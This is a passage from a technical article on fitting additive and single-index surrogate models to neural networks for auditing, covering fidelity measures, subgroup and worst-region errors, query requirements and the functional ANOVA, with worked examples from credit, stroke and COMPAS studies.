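# Additive and single-index surrogate models for auditing neural networks: fidelity and sample requirements

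## What a glass-box surrogate is and how an audit uses it

A glass-box surrogate is a simple, readable model that an auditor fits to a neural network's outputs to study the network. The technique is also called model distillation. It is most common in lending, medicine and criminal justice, where people act on a number from a network without being able to see how it was computed. Banks also have a regulatory reason to use surrogates. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), of the model-risk team at Wells Fargo, note in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* that regulators require the relation between a model's inputs and its output to agree with business knowledge. Nobody can check that by reading the network's weights.

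The network under audit, called the target network and written F, takes a list of inputs x = (x₁, …, xₚ), such as an applicant's income and debts, and returns one number. The auditor collects a sample of n inputs, obtains F's output for each, and chooses from a family of readable models the one that most closely matches those outputs. The auditor then reads this surrogate, written g, to draw conclusions about F. The fit doesn't use real outcomes, such as who defaulted or died. Páez points out in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that a scientific model normally represents a phenomenon in the world, while a surrogate represents another model.

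Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem as minimising L(g, F) + λR(g), where L measures the disagreement between the surrogate g and the network F, R penalises complexity, and λ sets how much fidelity the auditor will give up for a simpler g. They distinguish approximate surrogates from exact ones, which reproduce the original on every input. Some models have exact surrogates. For example, one algorithm compiles a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) into a single equivalent tree. An additive or single-index surrogate of a neural network will almost never be exact, so it matters very much how large the mismatch is and where it occurs.

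### The number being matched

Many target networks are classifiers, which output a probability p. Auditors usually fit the surrogate to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because log-odds and sums of curves can both take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A probability of 50% has log-odds 0, 73% has log-odds 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. One drawback, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes for linear surrogates, is that the coefficients then describe changes in log-odds, which are further from the final decision than changes in probability. An increase of 1 in log-odds moves one person from 50% to 73% but another from 95% to 98%.

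To compare g with F, the auditor squares the difference at each input and averages. This is the mean squared error, E[(F − g)²], where E stands for the average over a stated distribution of inputs, the evaluation distribution. Its size depends on the units of F, so auditors often divide by the variance of F:

R² = 1 − E[(F − g)²] / Var(F).

An exact surrogate has an R² of 1. A surrogate that ignores its inputs and always returns F's average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) fitted a nearly additive surrogate of 42 terms to neural networks that predict outcomes after a stroke, as a comparison for their main experiment. Its mean R² was 0.925, but its log-odds still differed from the networks' by 0.30 on average, enough to turn a 50% risk into 57%.

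### A curve for each input

An additive model is a constant plus a sum of curves, each a function of one input:

g(x) = c + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ).

A hypothetical lender's network computes the log-odds of default from income, loan repayments and payment record. An additive surrogate for this network might have a constant of −3 and one curve for each input. The income curve might fall from +0.8 at $20,000 a year to −0.6 at $100,000. The repayments curve might stay at zero until repayments take a third of income, then climb to +1.5. The payment record curve might fall from +1.2 just after a missed payment to zero as the years pass. For someone who earns $20,000, has repayments high enough to add the full 1.5 and has never missed a payment, the surrogate gives log-odds of −3 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 0 = −0.7, or a default risk of about 33%.

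Auditors like this model because those three plots and the constant are all of it. They can look for a curve that slopes the wrong way, a sudden jump, or a flat line where the lender claims an effect. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used such curves to examine a network trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Of the sixteen inputs with an expected direction, fifteen had curves that matched it. The curve for months since the applicant last opened a credit account rose where it should have fallen.

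An additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the invented example, heavy repayments add 1.5 to the log-odds whether the applicant is rich or poor. If heavy repayments have a different effect for each group in the lender's network, no choice of curves will reproduce the network.

### One set of weights and one curve

A single-index model first adds the inputs up, each with its own weight, and then applies one curve to the total:

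g(x) = m(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ).

The weighted sum is the index and the curve m is the link. Doctors use something of this form for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, as van Doorn, Brakenhoff and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases*, set it out, gives two points for an earlier stroke and two for an age of 75 or more. Heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74 bring one point each. That is the index. For the link one can take the stroke rates that Lerario, Gialdini and colleagues (2015), in *Risk of Ischemic Stroke after Intracranial Hemorrhage in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, measured in two million patients without a brain haemorrhage: 0.2% within a year at a score of 0, then 0.8% at 2, 2.1% at 4, 4.6% at 6 and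 7.8% at 8. (The score is not a surrogate, since the rates come from patients and not from a network. Only the form is the same.)

A woman of 70 with hypertension and diabetes and a man of 80 with an earlier stroke and no other conditions both score 4 on the index. The model predicts 2.1% for both because its prediction depends on the inputs only through the index.

The curve allows a restricted kind of interaction. Diabetes adds one point for every patient, but moving from 1 point to 2 raises the yearly risk from 0.4% to 0.8%, while moving from 5 to 6 raises it from 3.4% to 4.6%. In log-odds, the first step is about 0.7 and the second about 0.3. So the effect of diabetes depends on the patient's other conditions, but only through the total points they add.

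The weights have meaning only relative to one another, because doubling every weight and stretching the link to compensate leaves g unchanged. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A family of partial-linear single-index models for analyzing complex environmental exposures*, follow the usual convention of making the squared weights sum to 1 and the first weight positive. If the link rises throughout, a positive weight means that the output goes up with that input. If the inputs are also independent and on a common scale, the square of a weight is that input's share of the variation in the index. Wang and colleagues applied such a model to blood fats in 800 participants of a US health survey. Of eight substances, a form of vitamin E had the most positive weight and beta-carotene the most negative. If the link rises and then falls, the sign of a weight does not give a single direction of effect.

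Additive and single-index models are both special cases of the model that Vaughan and colleagues use, which sums several curves, each applied to its own weighted sum of the inputs. With only one curve, it is a single-index model. With one curve per input, each putting all its weight on that input, it is an additive model. Given enough curves, the sum can approximate any function as closely as desired, but each added curve gives the auditor more to read.

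### An example that fits neither form

A very small "network" is enough to show what happens when the target belongs to neither family:

F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂,

with x₁ and x₂ independent and each standard normal, that is, bell-shaped around 0 with variance 1. The product x₁x₂ makes the effect of x₁ depend on x₂. When x₂ is 0, raising x₁ by one unit raises F by 1. When x₂ is 1 the same change raises F by 2, and when x₂ is −2 it lowers F by 1. So F is not additive.

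F = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1 is not single-index either. A single-index function is constant along the parallel straight lines where its index is constant, whereas F is constant along hyperbolas. F can be written exactly as a sum of two single-index functions, (u + u²/4) − v²/4, where u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂.

### Global and local surrogates

The example also shows why it matters where a surrogate applies. A linear surrogate that fits F well near a point with x₂ = 0 gives x₁ a positive weight, while one that fits well near a point with x₂ = −2 gives it a negative weight.

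*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method of this local kind. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, queries the model on each, and fits a linear model with few terms, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. This explains a single prediction, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. Regional surrogates fall between local and global ones: they divide the inputs into regions and fit a simple model in each. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares surrogates of this kind.

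Auditors use additive and single-index surrogates as global descriptions of a network, with the same g applied to every input. Averaging local explanations to get a global description seems to work badly. On loan data, Tan and colleagues built curves by averaging the output of SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features. The averaged curves had a root mean squared error of 4.83 against the network's scores, compared with 1.74 for an additive surrogate fitted directly.

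### Two sources of error

When a surrogate misses F, there are two possible reasons. The family may contain nothing closer, or it may contain something closer that the auditor's sample was too small to find. Call the best member of the family g₀ and the fitted model ĝ. For additive models the mean squared error splits exactly:

E[(F − ĝ)²] = E[(F − g₀)²] + E[(g₀ − ĝ)²].

The first term is the approximation error. It depends on F, the family and the evaluation distribution, and no amount of data removes it. The second is the estimation error, which shrinks as n grows. No cross term appears because F − g₀ is uncorrelated with every additive function. If it were correlated with one, adding a small multiple of that function to g₀ would bring it closer to F, so g₀ would not be the best additive approximation. For single-index models, the cross term need not vanish, since the sum of two such models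 is usually not a single-index model. Their estimation error is the amount by which ĝ's mean squared error exceeds that of g₀.

Tan and colleagues in effect tested the first term. They trained one network on an additive formula and another on the same formula with three interactions added, using 50,000 simulated samples for each. Additive surrogates had an error of 0.07 to 0.08 on the first network and 0.35 on the second. Because the sample size was the same, the interactions most likely explain most of the difference.

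With a real model, the auditor can vary the sample size n to work out which error dominates. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did this in *Distill-and-Compare* for COMPAS, a proprietary score from 1 to 10 that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Their surrogate was off by 2.1 points when trained on 1,000 people, 2.0 on the full training set, and 1.98 with a further 3,000 people. A random forest, which is far more flexible, did no better at 2.02. So neither more data nor a more flexible surrogate would help much. Tan and colleagues suspect that COMPAS uses inputs missing from their data, which would in practice act like approximation error.

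### Drawn samples and chosen queries

Journalists at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS data through a public-records request. The auditors had people's records with scores attached but could not get scores for anyone else. Such data are drawn samples, meaning that the inputs come from some population and the auditor does not choose them.

An auditor who can query F can choose the inputs instead. After finding the odd curve in the FICO network, Tan and colleagues set the curve's input to a series of values in every applicant's record, kept the other inputs fixed, and ran the network again. The output rose for 70% of the records, which confirmed that the curve reflected the network and was not an artefact of the fit. Vaughan and colleagues compare surrogate modelling with computer experiments in engineering, where researchers design a simulation's inputs to suit their question. They remark that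 work on machine learning models often has to rely on observational data.

An auditor who chooses the inputs can easily create impossible ones, such as an applicant aged 19 with thirty years of credit history, and F will still return a number. A surrogate that uses its flexibility to fit such cases may fit real applicants worse. However the inputs are obtained, an ordinary trained network gives the same output each time for the same input. This makes fitting a surrogate a somewhat different statistical problem from fitting a model to the outcomes of a medical trial, which are partly due to chance.

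### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An audit that uses a surrogate involves three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the surrogate g matches the network F, whether F matches the world, and whether a readable model fitted directly to the outcomes would have done as well as F.

The loan data show that a surrogate can be more faithful to its network yet predict the true scores less accurately. Tan and colleagues fitted additive surrogates to a small network with 8 hidden units and a large one with two layers of 512. The small network's surrogate was more faithful, with an error of 1.15 in matching its network's output, compared with 1.74 for the large network's surrogate. But the small network was a poor model, and its surrogate had a larger error on the true scores, 2.82 compared with 2.35.

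The models that Liu and Yang trained on a stroke trial help answer the third question. They measured accuracy by the C statistic, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not. For death or dependency at six months, the neural network reached 0.791, while a logistic regression with a few curves and an additive model with up to ten pairwise interactions both reached 0.794. Using a readable model from the start would have lost no accuracy here. Rudin (2018) recommends this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explaining black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice and that people should design interpretable models instead.

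That is sound advice for choosing a model when the accuracies are this close, but it helps less when the network is already in use and belongs to somebody else. Two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different inputs, so a readable model of the outcomes is weak evidence about what F does with a particular applicant. An auditor can, however, model both F and the outcomes. *Distill-and-Compare* fits one additive model, with some pairwise terms, to the risk score and a second of the same form to the outcomes, using the same people and inputs. Subtracting one model's curves from the other's then shows where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support, provided that the first model matches F.

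## Measuring how closely a surrogate matches the network

An auditor who checks a surrogate has an advantage over someone who checks a forecast: the right answer is always available, because it is whatever F returns. The general recipe, which *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) traces to work from the 1990s, is to choose a loss L that scores the disagreement at one input and to average it over m inputs:

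(1/m) Σ L(F(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)).

The auditor still has to choose the loss and the inputs, and practice varies a lot. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and finds 34 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's, with measures ranging from the share of matching labels to squared error and correlation.

### Squared differences and R²

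The mean squared error E[(F − g)²] is in squared units, so auditors often take its square root. A mean squared error of 0.05 in log-odds corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22. R² equals 1 − E[(F − g)²]/Var(F), so it also depends on how much the network's predictions vary. A mean squared error of 0.05 gives an R² of 0.80 if Var(F) is 0.25, 0.95 if it is 1, and almost 0.99 if it is 4.

It therefore helps to report an error in the network's output units alongside R², as Liu and Yang do. In their main experiment, a large language model queried the stroke models and then wrote the surrogates. These surrogates matched the neural networks slightly better than the 42-term surrogate did, with a mean R² of 0.941 and a mean absolute difference of 0.269 in log-odds.

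Squared correlation resembles R² but is more lenient. For example, the surrogate g = 2F doubles every log-odds but still has a correlation of 1 with F. If F averages zero, the surrogate's R² is 0.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, generalises R² by letting the auditor replace F's average with another reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(g, F)/D(r, F),

where D is the mean squared difference on the evaluation distribution. (Burger applies the formula to probabilities, but it works on any scale.) A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the network and 0 means no improvement on r. A stronger reference than the average can be more informative. If a straight-line surrogate already has an R² of 0.90, an additive surrogate with 0.95 has a skill of 0.5 relative to it, so the curves remove half of the error that the straight lines leave.

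### Agreement on labels

Many classifiers are used to make yes-or-no decisions, and auditors often report the share of inputs on which g and F give the same label. This share is easy to interpret, but it can be misleadingly high when one class is much more common than the other. If F puts 95% of inputs in one class, a surrogate that ignores its inputs and always predicts that class agrees with F 95% of the time.

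Real networks can be more lopsided than that. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict which law students would pass the bar exam. When they trained one network towards equal predicted pass rates across racial groups, it predicted a pass for over 99% of students, so a surrogate that always predicts a pass would match it more than 99% of the time.

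The skill formula also works here, with the rate of disagreement in place of D. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 97% of labels, where a constant surrogate agrees on 95%, has a skill of 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.4. Another option is to compute agreement separately for each class, which gives the constant surrogate 100% on one class and 0% on the other.

Comparing labels also ignores how far apart the two outputs are. A surrogate that returns 51% where F returns 99% counts as agreeing, while one that returns 49% where F returns 51% counts as disagreeing. Some auditors instead use the C statistic, with F's labels in place of real outcomes. A constant surrogate scores only 0.5. But the C statistic depends only on ranking, so a surrogate whose log-odds are all a tenth of F's gets a perfect score.

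### Log-odds or probabilities

An auditor can also compare predicted probabilities. Burger derives an interpretation of their squared difference from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1. If F's probabilities were correct, using g's probability in place of F's would raise the expected Brier score by exactly the squared difference between the two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the corresponding increase in the expected logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. For a network probability p and a surrogate probability s, the divergence is p log(p/s) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

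These scales can rank two surrogates in opposite orders. For example, a network might give log-odds of 0 (a 50% risk) to half of the inputs and −5 (a 0.7% risk) to the other half. Surrogate A's log-odds are 0.5 too high on the first half and exact on the second. Surrogate B's are exact on the first half and 1.0 too high on the second.

| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| R² on log-odds | 0.98 | 0.92 |
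| R² on probabilities | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| Mean Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.015 | 0.002 |

A is better on log-odds, and B is better on the other two measures, because a small change in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at even odds and less than 0.01 at a risk of 0.7%, so large errors in log-odds barely change the probability when the risk is very low or very high.

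Which ranking matters depends on how people use the network. A lender who refuses anyone above a 50% risk should worry about A, which pushes borderline applicants to 62%. An insurer who sets prices by risk should worry about B, which turns a risk of 0.7% into 1.8% and would more than double the premium. An additive surrogate's curves are usually on the log-odds scale, so fidelity on that scale is the natural check on the plots the auditor reads. Reporting fidelity on both the probability and log-odds scales takes little extra work.

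Published fidelity scores often can't be compared because papers use different metrics. In recent work on local surrogates, for example, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity by R², while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root mean squared error between probabilities.

### Which inputs the average covers

A fidelity score belongs to a surrogate, a network and an evaluation distribution together. The small network F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ makes this easy to calculate. Take the surrogate g(x) = x₁ + x₂ and let the two inputs be independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The surrogate misses the product x₁x₂, so its mean squared error is s⁴. Since Var(F) = 2s² + s⁴, the result is

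R² = 2/(2 + s²).

The surrogate scores 0.89 with s = 0.5, 0.67 with s = 1 and 0.33 with s = 2, although F and g are the same functions in all three cases. Reporting 0.89 without naming the distribution therefore gives readers almost no information about how well g would match F on a more varied population.

Burger used five numerical columns of US census records, such as age, working hours and capital gains, to measure how often an auditor's made-up inputs are impossible. Adding random normal noise to real records produced impossible records 73% of the time, mostly because capital gains or losses were negative. Most people have zeros in both columns, and noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one goes negative in three cases out of four. Noise with the same correlations as the real data did no better. Drawing from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible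 records.

Inputs can also be possible but very unusual. In breast cancer data, a tumour's radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, 66% of the resulting pairs were outliers by a test based on real tumours, compared with 12% when the noise kept the correlation. Keeping the correlation made no difference for radius and texture, which are only weakly related.

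An auditor can still use unusual inputs to learn what F does with an applicant unlike any so far. But a score on these inputs measures something different from a score on the lender's actual applicants, so an auditor who needs both should keep them separate.

### What an average can hide

Even on the right distribution, a good average leaves room for large errors. Suppose that g is wrong by at least δ on a share q of inputs. Those inputs alone contribute at least qδ² to the mean squared error, so

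qδ² ≤ (1 − R²) Var(F).

This is the only limit that R² places on such errors. With R² = 0.95 and Var(F) = 1, the right-hand side is 0.05, which allows the following:

| Share of inputs | Largest possible error on all of them, in log-odds | What a 50% risk could become |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 1% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 0.2% | 5.0 | 99% |

These are worst cases, in which the surrogate is perfect everywhere else. Least-squares fitting tends to spread errors out, but not enough to remove the problem. For example, a lender's network might be additive except that it adds 1.0 to the log-odds of applicants who are both self-employed and new to the country. If 22% of applicants have each trait, independently, then 5% have both. The closest additive surrogate understates the log-odds of people with both traits by 0.60 and overstates those of people with exactly one trait by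 0.17. Its mean squared error is only 0.03, which gives an R² of 0.97 if Var(F) is 1. An auditor would see a modest penalty for each trait, although the network applies a large penalty only to people with both.

Burger observed a similar pattern with local surrogates for a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 locations near the network's decision boundary, fitted a logistic surrogate around each using 3,000 random points, and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The mean squared difference in probability was 0.054 over all test points but 0.109 over those close to the location the surrogate was meant to explain. The skill relative to a constant was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near that location. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so their errors barely affected the overall figures.

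An average error can also make a surrogate look worse than it is on the cases an auditor cares about. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits the error into a part from inside a region of interest and a part from outside it, each weighted by the probability that an input falls there. A surrogate that is accurate throughout the region can still have a high total error because it is inaccurate elsewhere. An auditor who cares only about applicants under 25 might wrongly reject a surrogate that matches the network well for that group.

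### Scores for subgroups and worst regions

The obvious remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each group that matters. Balagopalan and colleagues did this for additive surrogates of neural networks on four datasets. Label agreement in the worst group was below the average by 0.2 percentage points for predictions of reoffending, 0.8 for income, 1.2 for deaths in intensive care and 13.5 for the bar exam, where there were five racial groups. When the audited model was a logistic regression, which is itself additive on the log-odds scale, the bar-exam gap was only 0.9 points. The network's departure from additive form is therefore a likely cause of the larger gap, although the test set had only about 2,000 students and the worst group may have included few of them.

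The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. Giving small groups more weight did not help much either. When Balagopalan and colleagues fitted decision-tree surrogates to data with equal numbers from each group, the fidelity gaps between groups stayed about the same in most datasets.

Errors that lean one way are especially harmful in a fairness audit. Write the network's gap as the difference between its average outputs for two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap differs from the network's by exactly the difference in average signed error:

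gap(g) − gap(F) = E[g − F | group 1] − E[g − F | group 2].

If g is too low for one group and too high for the other, the surrogate can make a biased network look fair. In the bar-exam case, the additive surrogate's average error differed by 3.9 points between a typical pair of groups.

If the auditor includes group membership among an additive surrogate's inputs and fits it by least squares, the average error in each group is zero on the fitting data, because otherwise shifting that group's constant would improve the fit. The surrogate then reproduces the network's average gap between groups on the scale used for fitting, whatever its R². Individual errors within a group can still be large. The surrogate may also show an effect of race even when the network never receives race, so the auditor has to interpret that term as a summary of everything correlated with race.

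Subgroup scores only cover groups that somebody thought to check, so the auditor can also look for the worst group of a given size. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) defines the worst average loss over all groups that make up at least a share α of the population. The paper is about a model's errors on real outcomes, but the definition also works for (F − g)². If any set of inputs counts as a group, this worst average loss is the average of the largest share α of the squared errors. With R² = 0.95 and Var(F) = 1, the worst 5% of inputs have a root-mean-square error of about 0.53 log-odds if the errors are normally distributed, and up to 1.0 if they aren't.

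The worst 5% of people that the auditor finds this way may have nothing in common, so the paper's method lets the user restrict groups to those defined by chosen variables, such as age and region. Somebody can act on that result, but getting it requires estimating how the average error varies with those variables, which takes more data.

A simpler measure is the share of inputs on which the surrogate is close enough to the network. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, use coverage, the share of cases for which at least one of a small set of simple models comes within a tolerance ε of the original. For a single surrogate, coverage is the probability that |F − g| ≤ ε. "Within 0.3 log-odds for 92% of applicants" is easier to use than an R². Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, also count failures instead of averaging them, because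 terrible explanations for a few people and mediocre ones for many can produce the same average.

### Comparing the reasons as well as the outputs

A surrogate can match a network's outputs and still depend on different inputs. Suppose the network is F(x) = x₁, and a second input x₂ has correlation 0.98 with x₁, both with variance 1. The surrogate g(x) = 0.98x₂ has an R² of 0.96. An auditor who read it would conclude that the network relies on x₂ and ignores x₁, when the opposite is true. Subgroup and worst-region scores probably wouldn't reveal the error either, because the outputs agree nearly everywhere in the data.

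Dembinsky and colleagues use the term "internal faithfulness" for how closely a surrogate's reasons for its outputs match the network's, and they found only three publications that measure it. One approach is to run a method such as SHAP on both models and count the top-ranked features they share. Another is to compare the smallest input changes that would flip each model's decision.

An auditor can test an additive surrogate more directly by changing a single input and querying the network again, as Tan and colleagues did with the FICO network. If the input goes from a to b, the surrogate predicts that the output will change by hⱼ(b) − hⱼ(a) for every record. In the example, raising x₁ by 1 raises F by 1, but the surrogate predicts no change. Changing one of two nearly identical inputs creates cases that don't occur in the data, so Burger's figures on impossible records are a reason for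 caution. The auditor should keep the changes small or limit them to plausible values.

The same study shows that a surrogate's explanation can change while its fidelity stays nearly the same. Burger fitted LIME surrogates to a random forest for 250 people in the census data. Shuffling the columns of the fitting sample, which breaks the relations between features, changed the most important feature for 20% of people, but the mean squared disagreement with the forest rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Some of that instability is sampling noise, because drawing a new sample without shuffling also changed the top feature for 8% of people. Neither explanation has to be wrong, since different linear surrogates can fit a model with curves or interactions about equally well.

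### How many queries the check takes

The auditor should measure fidelity on inputs not used to fit the surrogate, because a flexible surrogate can overfit. The number of inputs needed for this measurement depends on how the errors are distributed.

Start with the easy case, in which the errors F − g are normal with mean zero and Var(F) is already known from a large sample. The squared errors then have a standard deviation of √2 times their mean, and a 95% confidence interval for R² with half-width w takes about

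m = 7.7 × ((1 − R²)/w)²

fresh queries. For an R² near 0.95 and a half-width of 0.01, that is about 190. For an R² near 0.80 it is about 3,100. If the auditor has to estimate Var(F) from the same queries, the number roughly doubles.

Measuring R² takes far more queries when the errors are concentrated on a few inputs. If the surrogate is exact on 95% of inputs and wrong by 1.0 on the rest, R² is again 0.95, but the same precision takes about 1,800 queries. If it is wrong by 2.2 on 1% of inputs and exact elsewhere, it takes about 9,500. The calculation that assumes normal errors is therefore least reliable for the surrogates that most need checking. In the 1% case, an auditor who relied on it and stopped at 190 queries would have a 15% chance of missing the bad region altogether, and would then report an R² of 1.00.

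An auditor needs about 3/q random queries to have a 95% chance of hitting a bad region at least once, where q is the region's share of the input distribution. The chance that m queries all miss it is (1 − q)^m, which falls to about 5% when m is 3/q. A region with 5% of the inputs therefore takes 60 queries, one with 1% takes 300, and one with 0.1% takes 3,000. One hit can reveal an error, but estimating its typical size takes many more. Estimating the mean squared error within a 1% region to within a fifth, again assuming normal errors, takes about 190 hits, or 19,000 random queries. If the auditor can name the region in advance and sample from it directly, 190 queries are enough, which is a good reason to list the groups of concern before starting.

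Checking a global surrogate takes far fewer cases than checking local ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who sees only a sample of cases, each with the classifier's decision and a local explanation that holds within some region around the case. They prove that the sample needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region, because the auditor needs several cases inside a region to test the explanation there. In one of their examples, with data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. That limit is about one case in 20,000 for ten inputs and less than one in a billion for twenty. A global surrogate has a single region containing the whole population, so the number of cases needed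 to estimate its average fidelity doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

### High fidelity without the network's accuracy

A faithful surrogate may still be a poor predictor, as the loan networks showed. *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tests this with linear surrogates. For each of four datasets, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs, and fitted a second linear model directly to the outcomes. Eshbaugh measures fidelity by the R² of the surrogate against the network and calls this the linearity score. One dataset was simulated from y = x sin x plus noise. The others covered medical insurance costs, concrete strength and California house values.

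The last column of the table is not from the study. It multiplies the network's R² on outcomes by the surrogate's fidelity.

| Data | Network, R² on outcomes | Direct linear model, R² on outcomes | Surrogate, R² on outcomes | Surrogate's fidelity to the network | Network's R² × fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.976 | −0.008 | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Insurance | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.919 | 0.797 |
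| Concrete | 0.859 | 0.594 | 0.582 | 0.666 | 0.572 |
| California | 0.791 | 0.576 | 0.566 | 0.697 | 0.551 |

The clearest case is the insurance data, where the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but predicts costs no better than an ordinary linear regression. It therefore loses the network's entire advantage over the regression. (The paper's text at one point gives the surrogate's R² on insurance costs as 0.67, but both results tables give 0.78.) Eshbaugh concludes that the parts of the network that a linear fit misses account for little variance but are critical for prediction.

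The direct regression is by definition the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data, so a linear surrogate could hardly beat it. If the network's errors on the outcomes are unrelated to its outputs and to the inputs, the surrogate's R² on outcomes should equal the network's R² multiplied by the fidelity. This product, shown in the last column, is within 0.015 of the measured value in all four datasets, so the surrogates lose about as much accuracy as their fidelity scores imply. Even a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 misses 8% of the variance in the network's outputs, which is about as large as the network's whole advantage over a linear model.

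The study is evidence against replacing the network with a surrogate on the grounds that the surrogate has high fidelity, and against using a surrogate to learn why the network predicts better than a simple model. It isn't evidence against auditing with a surrogate, because the purpose of an audit is to find out what F does, whether or not F is right. The scores apply only to linear surrogates. The simulated data have a single input, so an additive surrogate, with one free curve, could match that network almost perfectly.

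A later version, *Faithful to What?* (2026), adds a test that bears more directly on audits. Eshbaugh trained the California models on the middle 80% of the income distribution and evaluated them on both the middle and the tails. In the top tenth, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.675, slightly above the 0.651 in the middle, and it predicted house values better than the network did, with a typical error of $84,000 compared with $93,000. The surrogate therefore fails to reproduce some of the network's mistakes, which an audit is meant to find. In the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289, so the surrogate describes rather little of what the network does there. Part of that fall may be due to dividing by Var(F), since the network's predictions probably vary less among the poorest areas.

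## The best additive approximation of a network that is not additive

As the sample grows, a fitted surrogate approaches g₀, the member of its family closest to F. *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* (Stone, 1985) defined this limit for additive models as the additive function with the smallest mean squared difference from the target, and showed that spline estimates converge to it. If F is additive, g₀ equals F. Otherwise, the curves in g₀ depend on both the network and how the inputs vary together, and they can have shapes that querying one input at a time would never reveal.

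### Main effects and interactions

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) splits F into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

When the inputs are independent, every term has an explicit formula. The constant f₀ is the average of F. The main effect fⱼ(xⱼ) is the average of F at that value of xⱼ, minus f₀. The pairwise interaction fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) is the average of F at those two values, minus the constant and the two main effects. The term for a larger group of inputs is likewise the average of F at their values, minus the constant and the terms for all smaller groups within it. With ten inputs there are 1,024 terms, and an additive model can represent only eleven of them, the constant and the ten main effects.

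Each term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs while the others stay fixed. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to Var(F). In the network F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, the constant is 0, the main effects are x₁ and x₂, and the interaction is x₁x₂. The terms x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ each have variance 1, so the main effects account for two thirds of Var(F).

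How much of a function counts as interaction depends on the scale of the output. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give the example of x₁x₂ with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Its main effects account for 6/7 of the variance and the interaction for the rest. Taking the logarithm removes the interaction, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. For the same reason, a network can be additive in log-odds without being additive in probability.

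### Independent inputs

With independent inputs, the best additive approximation keeps the constant and the main effects and drops everything else. To prove it, write F = A + R, where A is the constant plus the main effects and R is the sum of the interactions. Let a(x) = a₀ + Σ aⱼ(xⱼ) be any additive function. Every term in R has at least one input other than xⱼ, and averaging over that input gives zero, so E[R | xⱼ] = 0 for every j. R is therefore uncorrelated with every function of a single input, and with A − a, which is a sum of such functions. This gives

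E[(F − a)²] = E[R²] + E[(A − a)²].

The first term does not depend on a, and the second is zero only when a = A. In the example, the best additive approximation is x₁ + x₂, with an R² of 2/3.

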